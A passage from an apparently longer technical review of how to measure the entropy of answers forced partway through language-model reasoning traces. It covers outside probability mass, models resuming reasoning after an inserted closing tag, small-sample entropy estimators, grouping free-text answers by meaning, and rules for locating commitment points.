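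When we rescale, we assume that those other outcomes would eventually divide among A, B, C and D in the same proportions as the 0.43 we can see. If instead they all led to A, the final distribution would be 0.87, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.48 nats. If they went to B, C and D in amounts that made those three equal, the entropy would be 1.38 nats, just below the maximum of 1.39. The same reading could therefore come from a fairly confident model or from one with almost no preference.

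Before discarding such a reading, the researcher should check which other tokens received probability. If most of the 0.57 is on a line break, the model may be about to answer normally, and adding the line break to the suffix should recover the answer. If it is on " b" or "**", the list of accepted tokens or the position of the reading is wrong. If it is on "Wait" or "Let", the model would probably continue reasoning, and the probabilities on the answer letters describe only the minority of cases in which it would answer at once.

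When no repair works, two rules are reasonable. The first is to discard the entropy if more than half the probability is outside the options, because the rescaled distribution then describes what the model would do less than half the time. The second is not to name a favoured option if the outside probability is larger than the gap between the top two options, because it could reverse their order. In the example, the outside probability is 0.57 and the gap is 0.20, so the entropy should be discarded and no favoured option named.

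The one-half threshold is a convention, and smaller amounts of missing probability can matter when the entropy is low. If A has probability 0.98 and B has an unidentified 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10 nats, but rescaling A alone gives 0. A study that depends on differences between very low entropies needs a stricter limit, perhaps 0.01.

Discarding readings can also bias the results. If outside mass is highest early in the trace or on hard questions, the remaining readings will make the model look more settled than it was. Researchers should fix their limit in advance and report how many readings they discard at each stage of the trace. Ivanova and colleagues describe rescaling the letters but give no figures for outside mass, so readers cannot tell from the published entropies how often this problem arose.

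### When the model carries on reasoning

Adding a closing tag does not guarantee that the model stops reasoning. Koh and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 2,087 questions from four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond. They used two existing methods to decide when to interrupt each trace. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and stops the trace if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and stops the trace when three consecutive answers agree. At the chosen point, the software inserted a closing tag and let the model write its reply.

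Sometimes the model kept reasoning in what should have been the reply, then wrote a second closing tag and answered. The table shows how often a second tag appeared, averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column is for an empty thinking block.

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR | Empty thinking block |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 0.0% |
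| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 60.3% |

A second tag never appeared when the model ended its reasoning by itself. The percentages for DEER and DynaSoR include those cases, so they understate the effect of an interruption. Among questions where the method stopped the model early, a second tag appeared at average rates of 22% with DEER and 43% with DynaSoR for R1-Distill-14B, and 46% and 25% for QwQ-32B.

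The problem is common in two of the four models and rare in the others. R1-Distill-14B and Qwen3-14B are about the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Koh and colleagues suggest that training may matter too. The low rates for Qwen3-14B are mildly reassuring about Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, but the researchers did not test it.

A second tag is probably more common when researchers force an answer after every sentence. DEER and DynaSoR interrupt the model when its trial answers are confident or consistent, whereas cutting at every sentence includes points where the model has hardly started reasoning. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on the MATH benchmark, a second tag was uncommon when the interruption removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine-tenths. QwQ-32B also wrote a second tag 77%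 of the time when its trial answer on MATH was wrong.

#### What happens before the second tag

The text before the second tag looks like reasoning. For R1-Distill-14B, it usually contained "Wait", which almost never appeared after the second tag. The text before the tag also tended to be longer when the interruption had removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67 over 168 cases), which suggests that the model was making up for the missing reasoning.

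Koh and colleagues tested a possible cause by increasing the model's attention to the inserted tag, which is the weight the model gives the tag when computing later tokens. With R1-Distill-14B and DEER, this cut the average rate from 16.3% to 3.8%. Increasing attention to the token just before the tag made the problem worse, so the improvement did not come from boosting attention in general. In QwQ-32B, the rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. QwQ-32B also resumed reasoning after an empty thinking block, so the researchers suspect that its behaviour is mostly a learned habit.

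The extra reasoning can change the answer. Among the 99 MATH questions on which R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning, accuracy was 91.9% with the extra reasoning and 79.8% when that reasoning was largely suppressed by increasing attention to the tag. An answer given after several hundred more tokens of reasoning is closer to a draw from p, the eventual-answer distribution, than to a draw from q. This is a particular risk when researchers generate forced answers in full, as they must for free-text questions.

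When only a single token is read, the model cannot resume its reasoning before answering, so the letter probabilities come from the point of interruption. A tendency to resume can still show up as outside mass, the probability on tokens other than the answer letters. A suffix that leaves room only for a letter may remove this outside mass without changing the tendency.

#### Preventing and detecting it

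Koh and colleagues also tried changing the text around the tag. These are the average results for R1-Distill-14B with DEER.

| Change | Second tag appears | Accuracy | Length of reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing tag only | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 |
| Answer phrase before the tag | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 |
| Two closing tags | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 |
| Start of an answer box after the tag | 1.6% | 74.2% | 136 |
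| Model prevented from writing another tag | 0.0% | 69.4% | 2,189 |

Putting an answer phrase before the tag almost eliminated the problem, which supports the order that Ivanova and colleagues use. This result comes from one model, though, and QwQ-32B might respond differently. The last row shows that a low rate of second tags doesn't guarantee a clean switch to answering. When the software blocked the tag, replies became longer and less accurate, so the model had not switched cleanly.

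A researcher can check for resumed reasoning by letting the model continue after the suffix until it finishes, at a sample of forced positions. The signs are a second closing tag, words such as "Wait", a reply much longer than those that follow complete traces, and a final answer that differs from the most probable letter at the cut. On MATH, R1-Distill-14B's replies after a DEER interruption had a median length of 1,187 tokens when a second closing tag appeared and 223 when it did not.

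The sample continuations need to be long enough to include any tag the model generates after the inserted one. For R1-Distill-14B, the median distance from the inserted tag to the last regenerated one ranged from 216 to 4,674 tokens, depending on the benchmark and the method of interruption. A check that stopped after 100 tokens would miss most of these second tags. Some replies also resume reasoning without producing another tag, so a few are worth reading in full.

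Forcing an answer at the end of a complete trace is a useful control. The most probable letter should nearly always match the answer the model gave on its own, and little probability should fall outside the answer tokens. If either check fails, the suffix, the tag or the list of tokens is probably wrong, and the earlier readings from the same set-up are unreliable too.

### What the interface has to allow

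The single-token method needs the original reasoning trace, a way to make the model continue from an edited copy of it, and the log-probabilities of the next token. A service that shows only a summary of the reasoning does not meet the first requirement, because a prefix of the summary is not a prefix of what the model wrote.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can meet all three. Ivanova and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, which accepted the partial traces and returned the log-probabilities. Hugging Face's Transformers library is slower but provides scores for the whole vocabulary, so no answer letter is missing. It also allows experiments on the model's internal computation. Koh and colleagues generated their traces with vLLM but switched to Transformers for the replies, because they could not alter the attention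 at each step in vLLM.

The provider of a hosted service decides which features are available, and these can differ between models on the same service. One model may return log-probabilities but not accept prefilled reasoning, or accept prefilled text only in the reply. Boppana and colleagues generated their traces through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. Two requests for the same model may therefore reach different software unless the researcher fixes the host, as they did.

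A short test can check whether prefilling works as intended, which the documentation may not make clear. The tester takes a simple question, writes a trace that ends by ruling out every option except C, adds the suffix and reads the probabilities. The tester then repeats this with the ending changed to rule out every option except B. If the service is continuing the supplied text, the probability should move from C to B. If it barely moves, or the output begins a new trace, the service has probably dropped the prefix or treated it as an earlier message.

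## Estimating the entropy from samples when answers are free text

Reading a single token works for option letters, but many questions have a number, a phrase or a piece of code as their answer. If the book question had no options, the model could write "3% profit" or "a profit of 3%", which begin with different tokens but mean the same thing. It could also write "3% loss", which begins like "3% profit" but means something else. The first token's probabilities therefore don't give the probabilities of the answers, and researchers usually estimate them by sampling:

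1. Add the forcing suffix to the prefix and generate n answers.
2. Extract the answer from each reply.
3. Put equivalent answers in the same group.
4. Divide the size of each group by n and apply the entropy formula to these frequencies.

Suppose five of eight forced answers to the book question are a 3% profit, and the other three are a 3% loss, a 2% profit and a 2% loss. The frequencies are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, so the entropy is 1.07 nats. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate because it puts observed frequencies into the entropy formula in place of the unknown probabilities.

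Some replies may contain no answer at all, and their share is worth reporting, like outside mass.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, even though each frequency is correct on average. By chance, some answers turn up more often in the sample than they should and others less often, and this tends to make the frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the average shortfall equals the average KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the true probabilities. For large n, an answer with probability p contributes about (1 − p)/(2n) to this divergence. With K possible answers, the contributions add up to

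bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2n)

For four equally likely answers and eight samples, the formula gives a loss of 3/16, or 0.19 nats. The exact average loss is 0.22 nats, because the formula is approximate for small samples. Eight samples can fall into at most eight groups, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 8, or 2.08 nats, even if the model is choosing among a hundred answers.

Averaging over many traces reduces random error but not this bias, which can also distort the shape of a trajectory. If the forced-answer distribution goes from an even spread over four answers to certainty about one, the true entropy falls by 1.39 nats. With eight samples per cut, the average estimate falls by only 1.17 nats, because the bias is largest when probability is spread over many answers and disappears when only one is possible.

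### Corrections and their limits

The Miller–Madow correction adds the expected loss back:

H_MM = H_plug-in + (K − 1)/(2n)

In the example with five matching answers and three others, the correction raises the estimate from 1.07 to 1.26 nats. For free text, however, researchers rarely know K. They can use the number of groups in the sample instead, but this makes the correction too small whenever the model could give answers that did not appear in the sample. Even when K is known, the correction can add error. If four answers are possible but the model is certain of one, it adds 0.19 nats to an estimate that was already right.

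The Chao–Shen estimator tries to allow for unseen answers. It takes the number of answers that appear exactly once, f₁, and estimates that the sample covers a share C = 1 − f₁/n of the total probability. It then scales each frequency p̂ down by C and gives extra weight to answers that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

H_CS = −Σ C p̂ ln(C p̂) / [1 − (1 − C p̂)ⁿ]

In the same example, three of the eight answers appear once, so C is 0.625 and the estimate is 1.62 nats. The same eight answers give 1.07, 1.26 or 1.62 nats depending on the estimator, so a study should report which one it used.

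Arora and colleagues compared several estimators on simulated distributions. With ten samples, Miller–Madow had the lowest error for five possible answers, the jackknife for ten, and Chao–Shen for 100 or 1,000. The jackknife recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared estimates from ten ordinary, unforced answers with a reference value from 100, using five language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their correction resembles Chao–Shen but uses a second estimate of how many different answers exist. It had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-3 12B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.79 for the plug-in estimate, 1.10 for Chao–Shen and 0.69 for the new correction.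 The reference value is itself a plug-in estimate, so the true shortfall is probably somewhat larger.

### When all the samples agree

Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33 nats. With eight samples, the possible results are:

| Split of the eight answers | Chance | Plug-in estimate (nats) | With Miller–Madow, using the groups seen |
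|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 1 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 6 and 2 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 5 and 3, or closer | 4% | 0.66–0.69 | 0.72–0.76 |

All eight samples agree 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the estimate is then zero. Neither correction helps. Miller–Madow adds nothing when there is only one group, and Chao–Shen's estimate of coverage is 100% because no answer appears only once. So an estimate of zero from eight samples does not show that the model is certain. When one answer differs, Chao–Shen overestimates the entropy at 0.61 nats. McCabe and colleagues found that their own correction also gave overestimates in a few cases where a very rare answer appeared early.

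The number of samples needed depends on the kind of precision required. The bias formula gives the number needed to limit bias. Random error also matters, and the standard error of the plug-in estimate is roughly the standard deviation of −ln p across answers, divided by √n. For the 90/10 split, that standard deviation is 0.66 nats. The chance that an answer with probability r never appears in n samples is (1 − r)ⁿ.

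| Aim | Samples per cut |
|---|---|
| Bias of at most 0.05 nats, 4 possible answers | 30 |
| Bias of at most 0.05 nats, 10 possible answers | 90 |
| Standard error of at most 0.1 nats, 90/10 split | 44 |
| Standard error of at most 0.05 nats, 90/10 split | 174 |
| 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability 0.1 | 29 |
| 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability 0.01 | 299 |

At 30 cuts per trace, taking 44 samples per cut means generating 1,320 forced answers for one trace. Even with short answers, this is far more work than reading 30 tokens, which may be why one study on entropy and stated confidence used only eight samples per cut. Eight samples are enough to distinguish an even four-way split from near-certainty, but not to reliably distinguish an entropy of 0.33 nats from zero.

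### Grouping answers by meaning

When the answers are numbers, a program can usually group them. It should treat 26 and 26.00 as the same answer, and perhaps 0.5 and 1/2. When the answers are code, researchers can run each one on the same inputs and group those with the same outputs, although two answers can agree on every test and differ on other inputs.

Phrases are harder to group because different wordings can have the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes the entropy over meanings rather than wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this measure in 2023. Usually, two answers go in the same group if a language model trained to recognise entailment finds that each implies the other. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that for multiple-choice questions this reduces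 to grouping by letter, and then applies the Miller–Madow correction to the resulting entropy.

Grouping errors can raise or lower the entropy estimate. Suppose all eight answers mean a 3% profit, but four are worded "3% profit" and four "a profit of 3%". If the program puts the two wordings in separate groups, the estimate is 0.69 nats instead of 0. If four answers are "3% profit" and four are "3% loss", and the program merges them because they look alike, the estimate is 0 instead of 0.69 nats.

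*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) found both errors in common tools. An entailment model gave pairs of correct answers a mean similarity of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other, as with "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the capital. A general-purpose text encoder made the opposite mistake, giving a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which the key fact had been changed. The researchers then trained an encoder to judge whether two answers to a given question state the same fact. Grouping answers with this encoder raised semantic entropy's mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.610 to 0.726. This is indirect evidence that the entropy estimates became more accurate, because a measure can predict errors better without being closer to the true entropy.

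McCabe and colleagues compared groupings of GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions with a person's labels. Where the person had put all the answers to a question in one group, the team's entailment method still separated 11% of the pairs. A wrongly separated answer often forms a group of one, which increases the Chao–Shen correction for unseen answers. If the program splits off one of eight equivalent answers, the plug-in estimate rises from 0 to 0.38 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate to 0.61. It is therefore best to check the groups before correcting for small samples. Splitting errors and sampling bias can also cancel out, so a plausible entropy estimate does not show that the grouping was right.

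When researchers compare several cuts of one trace, they should pool the answers from all the cuts and group them once. Otherwise the same two phrases might count as one answer at one cut and two at the next, and the entropy would change even though the model's answers had not. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the same kind of pooling to compare different models and clarifications of a question.

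### Using probabilities to account for unseen answers

If the software returns token probabilities, a researcher can estimate the entropy better than by counting answers alone. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, including the token that ends it, gives the probability of that exact wording. In the 90/10 case, a researcher who drew eight identical samples would then know that their answer has a probability of only 0.9, so the remaining 0.1 must belong to something not sampled.

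The standard way to compute semantic entropy from probabilities discards this information because it rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to one. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) keeps it. The method assigns the missing probability to the set of all possible answers, then divides it equally among the observed groups and one extra category for everything else. The observed groups get a share because an unseen wording may mean the same as one already seen. In the 90/10 case with eight identical samples, the method assigns 0.95 to the observed answer and 0.05 to anything else, for an entropy of 0.20 nats. This is still below the true 0.33, but closer than the standard method's estimate of zero.

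In the paper's example, the question is for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial*. Five sampled wordings name George VI (twice), "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. These wordings have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another. Their relative proportions are the same, so ordinary semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both. (The paper's table gives 2 bits, but its probabilities work out at 1.55 bits, which is 1.07 nats.) Evidential Semantic Entropy is 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second. For a vague answer such as "queen elizabeth", the method divides the probability between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth, instead of treating the phrase as a different answer from "queen elizabeth ii".

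Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models on four sets of questions, with five samples per question. Their measure beat each of seven alternatives at detecting wrong answers in significantly more than half of these 40 experiments. The margins over semantic entropy were often small. For Falcon-40B-Instruct, the AUROC rose by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, less than the reported margin of error on each score. The gain comes from counting probability that the samples miss. For example, when asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, this model answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. Semantic entropy was zero, but the new measure was 0.33 nats because it counted the fifth of the probability that the sampled wordings had left out.

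The method works poorly for long answers, because any exact wording is improbable and the samples miss nearly all of the probability. On a question about the mountain peak farthest from the Earth's centre, they missed 0.998 of it. The entropy estimate was 1.79 nats, which is ln 6, the entropy of a uniform distribution over six categories. The estimate therefore mainly reflected how many categories the method had created. Forced answers are usually short, which suits the method, but the experiments used ordinary short answers rather than answers forced partway through a trace.

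### Answer instability

When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can use the plain plug-in estimate. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call this estimate answer instability in *When Models Hesitate*, where they test how well it identifies errors. They gave two OpenAI and two Anthropic models 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, extracted the final answers and took the most common as the prediction. They did not force answers, so their measure estimates the entropy of the eventual-answer distribution before any reasoning, but the same calculation works for forced answers.

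All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model. The prediction was wrong in 9.5% of these and in 61.6% of the other 99, where at least one answer differed. The AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By type of task, it was 0.963 for constraints, 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for multiple choice. The constraint figure may not apply to other free text, because the researchers both grouped and marked those replies by whether they satisfied the constraint.

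Arana and colleagues report that instability performs about as well as semantic entropy. But their version of semantic entropy also groups answers by exact match after normalisation, and they acknowledge that the two measures are functionally the same on these tasks. The comparison therefore shows that entailment models are unnecessary for numbers and letters, but not whether they help with phrases.

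Five samples also give a very coarse scale. The lowest possible value above zero is 0.50 nats, for a split of four to one, so any threshold from 0 to 0.5 for withholding an answer gives the same results. In 40 of the 101 errors, all five samples gave the same wrong answer. More samples might have revealed disagreement in some of these cases, since a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give it in all five samples 59% of the time. Others are probably mistakes the model makes consistently, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

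### Why the average entropy per token is a different quantity

An approach that takes less compute is to generate one forced answer and average the next-token entropy across its positions. One study of change points in reasoning traces uses this method. The average is not the entropy over answers, as a two-token example shows.

Suppose the model's first token is "2%" or "3%", each with probability 0.5. It always writes "profit" after "2%", but writes "profit" or "loss" with equal probability after "3%". The three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy over answers is 1.04 nats.

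| Answer | Probability | Entropy at first token | Entropy at second token | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% profit | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 3% profit | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 3% loss | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The average entropy per token is 0.35 or 0.69 nats, depending on which answer the model generates, and neither matches 1.04. Weighting the sums by the probability of each answer does give the right value, 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.04. So a researcher can estimate the entropy over exact wordings by adding the token entropies in each sampled answer and averaging these sums over many answers, but not if each sum is divided by the number of tokens.

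It also makes the result depend on the answer's length. If the model always starts with "The answer is", three predictable tokens come before the same two uncertain ones. The entropy over answers is still 1.04 nats, but the averages fall to 0.14 and 0.28. The model could therefore seem to become more certain along a trace only because its forced answers became wordier. As with averages along a trace, the result also includes uncertainty about wording, so it is above zero for a model that is certain of a 3% profit but could word it in two ways.

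The average can still help predict errors. In experiments by Hoche and colleagues, its mean AUROC was 0.640 from a single answer, slightly better than the 0.610 for semantic entropy computed from 20 answers grouped by entailment. Giving more weight to the tokens that carry the fact raised the mean AUROC to 0.678, though the AUROC fell on one of the six datasets.

### Sampling temperature

The entropy depends on the sampling temperature, as it does when computed from token probabilities, and drawing more samples does not remove this effect. A 90/10 split between two single-token answers at temperature 1 becomes about 96/4 at temperature 0.7. The true entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.17 nats, and the chance that eight samples all agree rises from 43% to 71%.

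Many programs also drop unlikely tokens before sampling. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, like Hoche and colleagues, used a top-p setting of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.9. If the leading answer begins with a token of probability 0.92, this setting removes every alternative, and the estimate is zero however many samples the researcher draws. McCabe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without such a cut-off, which is the right choice for measuring the model's own forced-answer distribution. To measure how much a deployed system's answers vary, a researcher should use that system's settings instead. The temperature for the forced answers need not match the one used to produce the trace.

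## Reading the entropy over a whole reasoning trace

A single reading shows how settled the answer is at one cut. To find out when it settled, we force an answer at many successive cuts and plot the entropies. The horizontal axis can show the tokens written so far, which helps us estimate compute, or the share of the finished trace, which lets us compare traces of different lengths. The spacing of the cuts limits how precisely we can time a fall in entropy. With a reading at every tenth of a 10,000-token trace, we can only place a fall to within 1,000 tokens.

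*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi et al.) shows two such curves for Qwen3-32B. On the virus question, the entropy is already close to zero at the first sentence, where the model only says that it will analyse each statement, so the model must have been able to answer from the question alone. On the five-book puzzle, the entropy drops and stays low once the model has the full order, but the model then checks that order against every clue and goes through all five options.

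Ivanova and colleagues write that the curve is "rarely a smooth decline". Zhao measured how often the decline is smooth, using short free continuations instead of forced answers, and counted a curve as smooth if the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's curves were smooth on 68% of the school problems in GSM8K, but on only 27% of the harder problems in MATH-500. Its answers were also right more often when the curve was smooth (93.2% against 81.7% on GSM8K, and 63.7% against 30.4% on MATH-500). In a pilot with 300 problems, the total fall in entropy was almost unrelated to correctness.

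Some of the uneven curves are probably sampling noise, because Zhao drew only five answers per step. If a model gave one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 at every step, the true curve would be flat, but the estimated entropy would still rise at about 27% of steps. The estimate would never rise for a model that was certain throughout. An uneven curve may therefore mean that the model was unsure for much of the trace, not that it changed direction.

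### Does the entropy fall suddenly?

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that traces have two phases: entropy stays high for a long stretch, then drops abruptly and stays low. They ran three models on 100 random problems from Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a collection that covers mathematics, coding, science and logic. They forced an answer at regular intervals (every 128 tokens in their main experiments) and averaged the next-token entropy over the answer's tokens. This average also includes uncertainty about wording, as the previous section explained.

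The table gives the average position of the change as a share of the trace. The last column gives the correlation between a late change and a correct final answer.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 31.0% | 54.0% | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% | −0.26 |

Forced answers were right less than 20% of the time in the high phase and more than 60% of the time in the low phase. Xu and colleagues conclude that models settle earlier on easy problems, and that stronger models settle earlier than weaker ones. But the models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, which is weak evidence with only 100 problems.

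The main evidence that entropy falls abruptly is an average curve, but the averaging method would produce an abrupt fall even if entropy declined steadily. Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at the point where each one's entropy dropped most sharply. In 100-step traces whose entropy declines steadily by 0.01 nats per step, with random noise of 0.1 nats on each reading, the sharpest drop would typically be about 0.35 nats by chance. Averaging the traces after aligning them at these drops would cancel the noise everywhere else and leave a sudden drop in the middle of the curve, although no trace had a real one. However, noise of this kind could not keep the average high long before the drop and low long after it. The curve is therefore good evidence that entropy falls over a trace, but not that it falls suddenly.

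Aligning traces by the fraction of their length completed can cause the opposite error, making sudden drops look gradual. If ten traces each fall from 1.2 nats to zero in a single step, but at ten evenly spaced points, their average declines steadily.

It is better to look at individual curves. Xu and colleagues show six with a high plateau, then a sharp fall, then a low plateau. They also classified each reading in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, as closer to the high phase or the low one. Only 36% of traces entered the low phase once and stayed there, while 63% went back to the high phase at least once and 1% never left the high phase.

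So most curves do not look like the average, but this is a strict test. If a trace has 50 readings after a sudden fall and each has a 2% chance of looking high, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Some of the 63% could therefore be sudden falls with a few stray readings. In others, the model seems to have been briefly confident in an answer that it would later have corrected. DEER, which stops a model as soon as it is confident in a trial answer, lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy on traces that went back and forth and 3.3 on those that didn't. The exact losses are uncertain, because the accuracies in this analysis imply about 62% on complete traces, but the paper's main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark.

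Xu and colleagues also report that the entropies before and after the change have different distributions, but the two halves of a steady decline would differ as well. We also can't learn much from the position of the change on hard problems. If they located it at the sharpest drop, as they did for the average curve, the change in a curve of pure noise would fall halfway through on average, close to the 52–56% they found. The 30–34% on easy problems is harder to explain this way.

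*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) supports the idea of a sudden change. Across three model families and four benchmarks, it reports a sharp transition, often within a single step, after which the probability of the final answer hardly changes. In some configurations, up to 87% of the reasoning came after this point. But the paper found that the position of the transition depends mainly on model family, not task difficulty.

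The two findings may be compatible, because difficulty varies within a benchmark as well as between benchmarks. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured how far into a trace one answer's share of the eventual-answer distribution reached 0.8 and stayed there, in sixteen models on four benchmarks. As a fraction of trace length, the standard deviation of this point was 0.16 between models, 0.07 between benchmarks, and 0.32 among traces from the same model on the same benchmark. Differences between the problems Xu and colleagues classed as easy and hard would mostly be counted in that last figure.

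Ivanova and colleagues report a correlation of −0.09 between prefix length and entropy, but it pools many questions, so it can't show whether entropy falls suddenly or gradually within a trace. A correlation computed separately for each trace would show whether entropy falls, but not how suddenly, because sudden and gradual falls can give similar correlations.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues have a measure of suddenness that works on one trace and needs no alignment. For each of K steps, let J be half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. Then

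PR = (Σ J)² / (K Σ J²)

Over ten steps, PR is 1 if the distribution moves by the same amount at each step and 0.1 if all the movement happens in one step. PR has been applied to eventual answers, but it would work equally well on forced ones. Noise adds small movements at every step, which makes a sudden change look more gradual. PR also detects a switch between answers that leaves the entropy unchanged.

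### Where the answer counts as settled

Researchers often reduce a curve to a commitment point, the place from which the forced answer counts as settled, and report how much of the trace comes after it. The result depends heavily on the rule they use to decide when the answer is settled.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses the first prefix whose forced answer is correct. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the last point at which the forced answer changes, whether or not it is correct. Others set a threshold for the entropy or the probability of the leading answer, and may require the value to stay past it until the end of the trace.

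This invented trace has seven paragraphs, and the correct answer is B.

| Paragraphs kept | A | B | C | D | Forced answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | B | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | B | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | B | 0.70 |
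| 6 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 | B | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | B | 0.17 |

Five reasonable rules give five commitment points:

| Rule | Settled after paragraph | Share of the trace left |
|---|---|---|
| First correct forced answer | 1 | 86% |
| Entropy first falls below 0.3 | 3 | 57% |
| Last change of forced answer | 4 | 43% |
| One answer has at least 0.8 from here to the end | 6 | 14% |
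| Entropy stays below 0.3 from here to the end | 7 | 0% |

Depending on the rule, we could report that nearly all of this reasoning was unnecessary, or none of it. After paragraph 1, the model happens to favour B, but its entropy is close to the maximum. After paragraph 3, the entropy is very low, but the answer is wrong.

#### The first correct answer

Parekh and Goyal's rule is vulnerable to lucky guesses. If a model guessed independently among four options at each of ten cuts, it would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real forced answers at neighbouring cuts are not independent, but a weak early preference can still favour the correct letter. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the model can give the correct answer at a cut and whether its answer remains correct at every later cut. It also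 excludes replies in which the model resumes its reasoning.

The rule also needs an answer key, and it gives no commitment point when the forced answer is never correct. Parekh and Goyal call such traces uncommitted and count none of their steps as unnecessary. A trace whose forced answer is D from the first sentence to the last would be uncommitted if the correct answer is B.

This matters less for their purpose, which is to train models to write less after reaching the right answer. They labelled every step after the commitment point as unnecessary and trained a probe to recognise such steps. During reinforcement learning, traces with a high probe score earned no reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of traces that the probe flagged fell from 27% to 8%. A penalty on length raised that share to 37%, even though the traces became shorter. Accuracy at the end of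 training was 18.3% with the probe and 21.4% without it, a difference of four problems out of 131.

#### The last change of answer

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of traces. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both figures depend on the mix of tasks and on smoothing. The forced answer often switches to another option for a sentence or two and then back, so Datta and colleagues count a new answer only after it has held for several steps in a row. If we required three steps in the invented trace, B would count as the answer from paragraph 6 instead of paragraph 4.

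| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer changed, raw | Answer changed, smoothed | Tokens after last change, raw | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 555 | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 847 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 148 | 107 |
| Choice of tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 647 | 856 |

On numeric questions, the answer changed in about four traces out of five. The overall figure is low partly because the model almost never changed its choice of tool. The average of 760 tokens matches the smoothed column, and would be about 550 without smoothing. The average also seems to include only traces in which the answer changed. If so, the tool figures come from about two dozen traces at most, but have a quarter of the weight in the average.

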